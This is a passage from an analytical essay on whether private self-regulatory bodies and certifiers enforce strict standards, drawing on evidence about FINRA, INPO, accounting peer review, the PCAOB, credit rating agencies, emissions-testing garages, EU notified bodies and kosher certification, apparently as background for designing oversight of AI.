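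Companies were not assigned to the program at random, however, so members might have improved slowly for other reasons. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this by using characteristics that predicted whether a company would join. They found that Responsible Care increased members' pollution relative to comparable plants outside the program, but in a companion study they found that it reduced accidents.

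The results may differ because members cooperate most on dangers that could hurt them all, such as explosions, and less on routine emissions, which usually could not. A company also has good reason to copy a rival's method of preventing explosions, even if nobody will punish it for refusing. Sharing information can therefore improve safety without strict policing, but it works less well when members would save money by ignoring what they learn.

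The industry later tightened Responsible Care. Terry Yosie, who spoke for the industry in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security program that outsiders would verify. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that successful programs often use outside checks and need pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The studies of the 1990s are therefore good evidence about a program without outside checks, but weaker evidence about the later one.

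### Fees, peers and penalties

Member funding may affect what an accreditor requires more than how it treats one offender. Suppose an accreditor with 1,000 members that pay equal dues considers a minimum graduation rate that 300 of them would fail. Expelling one college costs the accreditor 0.1 percent of its income, but enforcing the new rule could cost it 30 percent. The accreditor may decide not to adopt the rule, and the 300 colleges would then face no discipline for their graduation rates.

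A levy would remove the accreditor's financial reason for avoiding the rule, but not the influence of its members. A president whose own college has a graduation rate of 35 percent may hesitate to punish another college for a rate of 30 percent, whoever pays for the inspection. The president may also expect the other college's staff to review the president's own college one day. These concerns could explain why colleges are reluctant to set strict academic standards for one another. However, the regional accreditors also used peer reviewers, and their sanctions did follow student outcomes.

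Colleges could still act as reviewers without controlling the standards. In a later review of reform ideas, GAO identified four approaches that would create new bodies to set academic quality standards, though they differ in who would assess and monitor schools. Accreditors that had to apply someone else's standards would find it harder to protect a large group of weak members by keeping the requirements vague. But a new standard-setter without peers' knowledge of how colleges work could choose crude measures. A strict graduation target, for instance, might encourage colleges to pass students who had learned little.

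Accreditors rarely withdraw accreditation, probably in large part because the penalty is so severe. Closing a college can leave students with debts and unfinished degrees, and a town may have only one hospital. A representative of one accreditor told GAO that policymakers thought accreditors withdrew accreditation too rarely, but that the local public could react angrily when an accreditor did so. An accreditor funded entirely by taxpayers would face the same problem.

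However, weak inspection methods may better explain why the Joint Commission missed so many deficiencies, and vague academic standards may better explain why national accreditors' probations did not correspond to student outcomes. Fear of closing an institution is a less plausible explanation, since the Joint Commission could have reported deficiencies and required the hospital to correct them, and a college on probation keeps its federal aid. Member funding or peer control could have contributed to both the weak methods and the vague standards.

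Accreditors use lighter penalties more often than they withdraw accreditation. Of the 66 schools that lost accreditation in GAO's study, 45 had received an earlier sanction. But a warning or probation has no automatic effect on a college's federal aid. The Department of Education can require a financial guarantee or make a college pay out student aid before the government reimburses it. Yet GAO found that the Department did not systematically use accreditors' sanctions to decide which schools to examine. If probation automatically led to one of these measures, accreditors could penalize a bad college financially without forcing it to close.

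## Does a government regulator behind the body make it strict?

The Department of Education took nearly six years to remove ACICS for good, so a government backstop can exist in law and still work very slowly. Braithwaite's case for enforced self-regulation depends on firms taking the backstop seriously. Stockbroking, nuclear power and accounting are useful tests because each has a private overseer that firms cannot easily escape, backed by a federal agency.

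### How the SEC controls FINRA

Congress allowed American stockbrokers to form self-regulatory associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC the following year. Membership was voluntary until 1983, when Congress made it mandatory for nearly every broker that deals with the public. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

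FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Most of them can't take effect until the SEC approves them. The SEC can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. If FINRA fails to enforce its own rules, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities or take away its registration.

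Because membership is compulsory, members' payments work much like a levy. In 2025 FINRA had operating revenue of $1.66 billion. About 60 percent came from regulatory charges, which depend on things like a firm's trading, income and staff numbers. Another 23 percent came from fees for particular services, such as exams for new brokers, and 17 percent from contract work, mostly for other regulators.

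FINRA's charges are compulsory, but members can still argue about their size, as the rebates in 2025 show. FINRA's board approved $150 million in rebates that year, about 13 percent of what the regulatory charges would otherwise have brought in. FINRA also planned to spend roughly 10 percent less in 2026 than it had budgeted for 2025. Busy markets had produced a surplus, so the rebates are not evidence of leniency.

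A body that keeps the fines it collects might punish too much, but FINRA does not depend on fines for its running costs. It may spend them only on approved purposes, such as investor education and one-off technology projects. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, its 2025 fines paid for $74.2 million of spending, equal to about 4 percent of its revenue.

Under FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, public governors must outnumber industry governors. FINRA lists 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive, while Thomas counts 12 public governors. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, which gives the industry strong influence on the board, but industry governors cannot outvote everyone else.

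### What FINRA and its predecessor missed

The SEC used its power over the brokers' association most forcefully in the 1990s. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined prices for 100 heavily traded shares and found that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. All the dealers gained from wide gaps, so DeMarzo and colleagues would expect an SRO to neglect this kind of offence. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers and required it to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

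The backstop worked in that case, but only after two academics found the pattern in trading data. Nobody did the same in time to protect the customers of Bernard Madoff, whose multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme collapsed in December 2008. According to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades and had conducted a separate trading examination every year since 1997.

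Madoff ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which the SEC supervised and FINRA did not. FINRA had less of an excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, whose brokers sold fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. In April 2009, FINRA set up a special committee, led by former GAO head Charles Bowsher, to examine its handling of both cases. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) found that at least five sources had given FINRA's predecessor credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be fraudulent.

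According to InvestmentNews' *Finra's flaws exposed*, the committee wanted FINRA to make detecting fraud a central part of its examinations. Investment Executive reported that the committee also told FINRA to stop relying almost entirely on data supplied by member firms.

The government's examiners had made the same mistake. A review by the SEC's inspector general (2009) found that they had not obtained trading data from an independent source to check Madoff's claims. If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious. They also closed examinations without resolving many of the questions they had raised.

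Two overseers that each miss 40 percent of frauds will together miss only 16 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but they may miss almost 40 percent if both rely on the same false records. The SEC therefore added much less protection than its legal powers suggested. Madoff's fees are also a poor explanation for the SEC's failure, because he did not fund the agency.

### Brokers who offend and stay

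Spectacular frauds are rare, so they reveal little about everyday discipline. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records on about 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, which included regulatory penalties and customer disputes that ended in a payment. At some of the largest firms, the figure was more than 15 percent.

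About a third of the offenders had offended more than once. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so a regulator would have had a fairly good idea of whom to watch from their records.

About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of that group found another job in the industry within a year. Firms that hired offenders tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff.

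These figures do not show how FINRA compares with a public regulator, since the study had no similar group of brokers under direct government supervision. FINRA also deserves some credit for publishing the records that made the research possible. But it can bar individuals, and the high rate of repeat offending suggests that it could have done so more often. In 2021 the SEC approved a rule that lets FINRA require firms with unusually many past problems to set money aside or accept limits on their business.

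FINRA barred 187 people in 2025 and expelled one firm. Its disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Better behaviour could explain the fall, as could FINRA's growing use of informal settlements that let a firm fix a problem early. InvestmentNews links it to the Trump administration's lighter approach to regulation. If that is right, FINRA may have become more lenient because its supervisor did, which Braithwaite's model does little to prevent.

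### Alpine's challenge to FINRA's powers

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the body must remain subordinate to a public agency. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, has argued that FINRA exercises government power without enough government control.

In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. It barred Alpine permanently and ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million and stop the conduct. FINRA later accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, and began an expedited case to expel it.

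A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel Alpine in this way before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA then changed its rules to require such a review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact but open to future challenges (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025).

Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit on 23 April 2026. She decided seven of its eight claims in FINRA's favour and said her court had no jurisdiction over the other, about the right to a jury trial, which would have to go directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Her main reason for ruling in FINRA's favour was that the SEC can review or change almost everything FINRA does. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would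 appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

Other challenges were under way. In October 2026 a broker whom FINRA had penalized asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own disciplinary process, according to *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026). Another case, brought by the North Carolina broker Frank Black, was before a federal appeals court.

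Black's case raises the question of how active the SEC is. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, an advocacy group opposed to FINRA's powers, complains in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) that he waited four years for the SEC to decide his first appeal. His whole dispute lasted ten years. Foretek (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* that judges seemed unsympathetic to a brokerage's complaint that the SEC took too long to review penalties the New York Stock Exchange imposed in 2013.

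A lawyer for brokers argued to Financial Planning that the SEC's review is symbolic because it relies on FINRA's record. His complaint is that FINRA is too harsh, but relying on FINRA's record could also hide leniency. A broker whom FINRA has wrongly let off has no reason to appeal, so the SEC can learn about the case only through complaints or its own inspections.

The courts' insistence on SEC control therefore protects firms from unfair punishment more than it makes FINRA strict. Any AI body modelled on FINRA would need a similar supervisor. But requiring FINRA to get the SEC's permission before expelling a firm can give that firm more time to harm its customers.

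### Nuclear utilities as hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, kept all its powers.

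The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO put pressure on its members. Teams of INPO staff and employees of other utilities regularly visited each plant. They reviewed paperwork and watched people work, and INPO then rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO kept the ratings from the public, but its president showed them to the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where those whose plants had done badly had to face their peers.

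Plants with worse ratings also paid higher premiums for property insurance, which utilities bought from a company they owned together. Federal law gives utilities another reason to care about one another's plants. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum is now well over $100 million per reactor, so a utility with four reactors could owe more than $400 million for an accident at another utility's plant.

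Rees's title refers to this shared vulnerability. Utilities also feared that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against nuclear power or lead the NRC to shut plants whose operators had done nothing wrong. Most utilities were local monopolies at the time, so they could share safety methods without helping a competitor.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing letter about its managers, and the chief executive soon left. In Rees's view, the threat of the NRC gave INPO authority it would not have had alone, but at Peach Bottom that threat was not enough until the NRC shut the plant.

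The industry's performance improved greatly in INPO's first decade. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. The NRC also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed.

INPO and the NRC both failed seriously at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years, despite visits by INPO's evaluators and the full-time presence of NRC inspectors at the plant.

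In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The company objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Although the NRC takes no voluntary dues from the company, its inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had influenced the decision.

INPO's part in the failure is hard to judge because its ratings are confidential. Secrecy probably encourages plant staff to speak frankly, as Braithwaite expected of company inspectors. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing the ratings with what later happened at each plant, which would be the best test of whether INPO's evaluators are strict.

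### From peer review to inspection in accounting

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another under a program that their professional association started in 1977. Each firm that audited listed companies had another firm check its quality controls, normally every three years. A private Public Oversight Board monitored the program, but the board was funded by the association and could not discipline anyone.

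In 2000, at the SEC's request, the board planned special reviews of whether the largest firms were obeying the rules on auditor independence. The association said it would not pay for them. Even with the SEC's backing, the board could not count on the money to investigate the largest firms.

Peer review lost its remaining credibility when Enron collapsed. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean peer review around the time Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The large firms reviewed one another, so they had the same reason as colleges to be lenient.

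The peer review program still had some value. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* that accounting firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones. Clients evidently thought the reviews gave them some information about quality. Smaller firms received most of the critical reviews, so the result is less reassuring about the largest firms.

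The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints the board's five members, no more than two of whom may be certified accountants, and approves its rules and levy-funded budget. The board's own staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and other firms at least every three years. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

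Inspectors from the new board have been much more critical than the large firms' peer reviewers were. They found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. They deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rates across all audits are probably lower.

Better evidence comes from foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some countries let the board's inspectors in, while others kept them out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors the board could inspect issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than those it could not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began. The threat of inspection seems to have made the auditors stricter even though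 they still chose their clients and took fees from them.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) reports that people choosing an auditor had less public information about the quality of audit firms after the change, and that clients did not respond to the board's reports as they had to peer reviews. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year.

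Firms can also defeat an inspector they do not control. KPMG hired staff from the board and used leaked information to learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019.

The levy protects the board from the firms it inspects, but not from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC. The proposal failed because it did not fit the Senate's rules for budget bills. The board was still operating in 2026, but the SEC had appointed a new chair and several new members and approved a smaller budget. An administration that wants lighter inspections can probably get them without abolishing the board.

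### Surveillance and threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined whether American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Some facilities that accepted the offer then improved, while for others the promise was mostly symbolic.

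Facilities were more likely to carry out their commitments if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to carry out commitments if they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

The result on surveillance supports the enforcement pyramid, because self-policing worked best where the state could see what firms were doing. The result on threats fits the pyramid's approach of starting with persuasion. Managers may improve a plant properly when they choose to do it, but do only enough to make the pressure stop when they sign a commitment under pressure.

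The same result fits the higher levels less well, because firms that promised to police themselves under pressure were less likely to mean it. The findings on poor compliers raise a similar problem, since persuading a firm with a bad record to police itself may waste time, and inspecting it directly from the start could work better.

The results on threats have another possible explanation. Conscientious firms may have volunteered early, leaving mostly reluctant ones for the regulator to threaten. The threatened firms would then have performed worse even if the threats did not change their behavior. Short and Toffel could adjust for a facility's past record and other measurable differences, but not for everything that made its managers willing to volunteer.

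Regulators should rely less on promises they extract from firms with bad records. Ayres and Braithwaite could accept this by letting regulators start such firms higher up the enforcement pyramid. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to traditional enforcement but cannot replace it.

### Four features and very few cases

The private overseers differ in whether firms can avoid them, how they get their money, whether firms pay for one another's failures, and who supervises them.

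| Overseer | Can a firm avoid it? | Who pays | Shared liability | Supervisor | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Hardly ever | Members, through compulsory charges | Limited | The SEC, with wide powers but slow appeals | Regular discipline, but major frauds missed and many offenders rehired |
| INPO | Hardly ever | Member utilities | Large | None directly, but the NRC can close plants | Big improvements in safety, with a near-disaster at Davis-Besse |
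| Accounting peer review | With difficulty | The firms and their association | Little | The SEC, at a distance | Some useful reviews of small firms, but few problems found at large ones |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Only by giving up listed clients | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy | Little | The SEC, which appoints the board | More critical inspections and better audits abroad |

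FINRA's members share some liability because brokers pay into a fund that compensates customers of failed firms. After Madoff's firm collapsed, the fund sharply raised its charges on the whole industry. But the fund's limits keep those costs well below what a nuclear accident could cost a utility.

The evidence best supports the idea that a regulator makes the body stricter when it supervises actively and has its own information. The foreign audit study comes closest to isolating the effect of inspection, and Short and Toffel also found that surveillance was associated with better self-policing. The legal power to intervene is much less effective by itself. The SEC had that power over FINRA's predecessor and the accountants' peer reviews, yet both were lenient towards large firms for years.

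Compulsory membership seems necessary for strictness, since an offender could otherwise leave, but the Madoff and Stanford frauds show that it is far from sufficient. A levy also helps less than one might expect, given that FINRA has had something close to one for decades. It probably helps most where a few large firms could otherwise refuse to pay for an investigation, as the big accounting firms did in 2000.

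INPO is the best argument for shared liability, because its member utilities had much more to lose from one another's mistakes than brokers or accountants did. But it is only one case, and the utilities also faced little competition and a regulator that could close their plants.

If each of the four features were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and these cases cover at most four of them. The move from peer review to the Oversight Board also changed several features at once, because Congress replaced the inspectors, their source of funding and their powers in a single law.

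## Does competition among certifiers lower standards?

FINRA, INPO and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board have no direct rivals, so a firm that dislikes their findings can't take its business elsewhere. Car owners and medical device makers, by contrast, can switch to another inspector or certifier. If the theory of forum shopping is right, standards should be lower where customers have more choice.

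### A third rating agency

For decades Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, sea and road transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences between industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded to Fitch's growth.

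The older agencies' credit ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine after adjusting for each company's finances. The effect was larger for heavily indebted companies, which had more to gain from a good rating.

The ratings also became a worse guide to risk. In industries where Fitch had a 13 percent share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch had 31 percent, the ratio was only 2.2. These ratios are based on fewer than 200 defaults, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

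Becker and Milbourn think that competition made ratings less reliable by reducing the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. Issuers hiding bad ratings can't explain the decline, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn also found that companies' accounts predicted defaults as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which suggests that defaults there were not harder to predict.

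In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) also used Fitch's market share but controlled for unobserved differences among industries. They found no relation between that share and the level of ratings. Their result casts real doubt on the claim of inflated ratings but bears less directly on the finding about defaults.

In insurance ratings, a new competitor was stricter than the incumbent. A.M. Best had a monopoly on rating insurers until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that S&P set higher standards than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The insurers that sought a second rating from S&P were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. Suppose one grade covers some insurers with a 1 percent chance of failure and others with a 3 percent chance. The safer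 insurers will pay a stricter agency to distinguish them from the others if their customers notice the difference.

### Emissions tests in New York

Car owners in New York State choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, and most customers want their cars to pass. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and a garage that lost a customer could also lose repair work worth far more than the fee.

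In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The garages had an average of 1.6 competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. After adjusting for neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage, the researchers found that each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Since 93 percent of cars passed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would have failed. The difference for the first competitor was about three times this average.

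The details suggest cheating more than better repairs. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, were no more lenient when more garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on results for cars built from 2001 onwards, which were harder to cheat on. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored data, but the test rules allowed these newer cars fewer missing readings. New garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded much more strongly to competition.

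Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes in four years. This effect is small, since garages failed about two million cars over the same period. But drivers can travel more than two blocks, so even a garage with no close neighbour had competitors, and the study can't show how strict a true monopoly would be. The researchers also don't claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open.

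In 2010 state officials audited every garage at least once, sometimes undercover. They revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, which together affected about 1.5 percent of garages.

### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, a company that makes a higher-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government has authorized to assess devices. Most notified bodies are private. The manufacturer can choose one in any member country and pays its fees. The certificate is valid throughout the EU.

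For many years each government also supervised its own notified bodies with little outside help. A country could gain jobs and fees from a lenient body while patients elsewhere bore most of the risk, so competition could weaken the supervisors as well as the certifiers. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a metal hip implant whose design had known dangers, and found a notified body prepared to approve it.

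The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, which gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone, and it didn't inspect the company's business records or the implants themselves. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison in 2013.

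The lawsuits against TÜV Rheinland took much longer. A French court held it liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021, a Paris appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. In a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules.

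PIP is better evidence of weak inspection than of auditor shopping. TÜV Rheinland was an established company, and the court cases concerned how it had inspected PIP, not why PIP had chosen it. Competition may still help explain why inspections were so light. A notified body that insisted on surprise visits when the law didn't require them could lose clients to one that announced its visits in advance.

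After the scandal, governments began to check one another's certifiers, known as notified bodies. Teams of officials from several countries and the European Commission carried out 25 joint assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014. Notified bodies took part voluntarily, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) introduced mandatory joint assessments. According to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, the officials found problems at every notified body they assessed, and at least eight countries restricted what their notified bodies could do. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, reported that at least five of the first twelve assessed had been sanctioned.

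Many certifiers then left the market. The number authorized under the main medical devices directive fell from 73 to 63 in a year, according to Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015). The director of Team-NB, the certifiers' association, attributed the decline to tighter regulation and the greater expertise the work now required. Team-NB lost members after it made them sign a code of conduct. By March 2025, 51 certifiers were authorized under one or both of the EU regulations that had replaced the old directives.

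The certifiers that stayed seem to have become stricter. SRA's *EU medtech notified bodies continue with tough act* (2015) reported that they withdrew more than 1,000 certificates in 2014, for reasons that included serious faults and manufacturers' refusal to be audited. By April 2014 more than 40 notified bodies had introduced or were finalizing procedures for surprise audits, but the Commission admitted at the time that it had no reliable information on how many of these audits had taken place or what they had achieved.

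Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body. However, a 2017 regulation stops them from applying to two at once for the same assessment. They can still apply to another after a refusal, but they must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.

Stricter designation also left too few notified bodies to reassess all the devices already on sale. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines by several years, partly to prevent hospitals from running short of devices.

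### Colleges that change accreditor

American policy has moved towards giving colleges more choice of accreditor. Until 2020 each regional accreditor had its own territory, so most public and nonprofit colleges had little choice. The Department of Education then removed the boundaries. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Department to resume recognizing new accreditors and to make it simpler for colleges to switch. The following month, the Department withdrew its stricter guidance on switching.

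Supporters of the change want to stop existing colleges from controlling who can compete with them. Existing colleges help run the accreditors, so a new college with cheaper or unfamiliar methods may have to satisfy people from the institutions whose students it hopes to attract. If a college has only one available accreditor, it has to comply even with costly demands that do nothing for students.

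Opponents of competition worry that colleges will leave accreditors that ask awkward questions. In 2021 the accreditor for the southern states questioned the University of Florida's decision to stop professors from testifying against the state. It also raised a possible conflict of interest in the search for a new president at Florida State University. In 2022 Florida passed a law requiring its public colleges to change accreditors. State leaders said the accreditor had overstepped its role, while critics said Florida was punishing it for doing its job.

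In June 2025, public university systems in Florida and five other southern states announced a new accreditor, the Commission for Public Higher Education. It might understand public universities better than an accreditor that also covers private ones. But the systems that created it also run the universities it would judge, which brings it close to self-regulation. Its accreditation won't give a college access to federal aid until the U.S. Department of Education recognizes the commission.

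Federal law limits colleges' ability to escape sanctions by switching accreditors. A college must show reasonable cause for the change. A new accreditor generally can't restore a college's access to federal aid if, within the previous two years, the college lost its accreditation or resigned under threat of losing it. But a college that expects trouble can still leave before its accreditor makes a formal threat.

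It will take years to see how students fare under the new accreditors. The best evidence so far is GAO's finding that regional accreditors' sanctions tracked student outcomes, while national accreditors' sanctions did not. At the time, each regional accreditor had its own territory, while career colleges could choose among several national accreditors. The finding fits a race to the bottom, but the two groups also had very different members, which could explain the difference.

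### Why rival kosher agencies stay strict

In *Kosher* (2013), the legal scholar Timothy Lytton argues that kosher certification in the United States is reliable, despite conditions that ought to favour leniency. More than 300 private agencies certify kosher food, food companies choose and pay them, and a shopper can't taste whether the gelatin in a sweet is kosher.

Kosher certification wasn't always reliable. In the 1920s, New York City officials estimated that about 40 percent of the meat sold as kosher was not. Butchers and slaughterhouses often paid the people who supervised them, and the trade had a history of price-fixing and violence. Jewish customers cared about kosher law then too, so their concern alone was not enough to prevent fraud.

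Lytton credits the improvement to independent agencies that trained their inspectors and put recognizable symbols on packages. Observant Jews are a small minority of the people who buy kosher food, but they pay close attention to the symbols and tell one another about mistakes. A company wants a symbol that these customers trust, so the most lenient agency is a poor choice even if its inspections are cheap.

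Agencies also depend on one another's approvals. A biscuit may contain an emulsifier and a flavouring that other agencies have certified, and an agency that approves the biscuit is vouching for both. If it doubts another agency's work, it can tell the biscuit maker to buy the ingredient elsewhere. Suppose an emulsifier maker has 50 customers, and 40 of them use agencies that reject a lenient agency's symbol. The emulsifier maker would lose those 40 customers if it chose the lenient agency.

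Rival inspectors make mistakes easier to discover because they visit many of the same suppliers and understand the technical details. An agency has a commercial reason to report a competitor's mistake, and a religious one if its staff believe customers are unknowingly breaking Jewish law. It also has a reason to be careful, since competitors will be looking at its own work.

Lytton's evidence is mostly historical and based on how the industry works. Nobody has repeated a large sample of kosher inspections the way engineers repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat, so the error rate is uncertain. But he gives a convincing reason why competition could make client-paid certifiers stricter.

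### Who notices a lenient certifier

Kosher symbols and emissions certificates differ mainly in who uses them. Customers can refuse to buy a product if they don't trust its kosher symbol. Drivers need an emissions certificate only to satisfy the state, which accepts certificates from all licensed garages on equal terms, and they would usually prefer a pass to an accurate result. College accreditation is somewhere in between, since students may care about quality but the government releases federal aid whichever recognized accreditor a college uses.

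The user must also be able to find out about mistakes. Becker and Milbourn point out that competition seems to improve the work of equity analysts, who predict companies' profits and share prices. Investors pay the analysts indirectly and soon learn whether their short-term predictions were right. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before they mature. Kosher customers can't check the food themselves, but rival agencies do much of the checking for them. Hardly anyone who saw a PIP implant's certificate could test the silicone inside.

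Finally, the certifier has to lose something when it is wrong. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America made more than 700 people ill. A private auditor working for the company had rated one of its plants "superior". Nestlé had inspected the company's plants itself and refused to buy from them. Nestlé risked having to recall its own products, whereas the auditor had much less at stake. TÜV Rheinland faced large claims over PIP, but only years after it had collected its fees.

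Competition is most dangerous where all three conditions are missing. They are largely missing in emissions testing, since the certificate satisfies a legal requirement, the harm is spread among people who never see the test, and a lenient garage usually keeps its licence. Where customers or rival certifiers can punish leniency, more competition may do no harm or even help.

### The trouble with a single certifier

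Bennett and colleagues suggest that a monopoly may be better in a market like emissions testing, even if it charges more. But the Joint Commission's record with hospitals suggests that a lack of rivals isn't enough to make a certifier strict.

A monopoly also gives less information than two good certifiers could. In the theory that Doherty and colleagues tested, a single rating agency puts companies of different quality in the same grade and leaves some companies unrated. A second certifier gives the public another opinion and lets the government compare results. Officials can ask why one certifier missed a fault that the other found, but they may never hear about a fault that a sole certifier misses.

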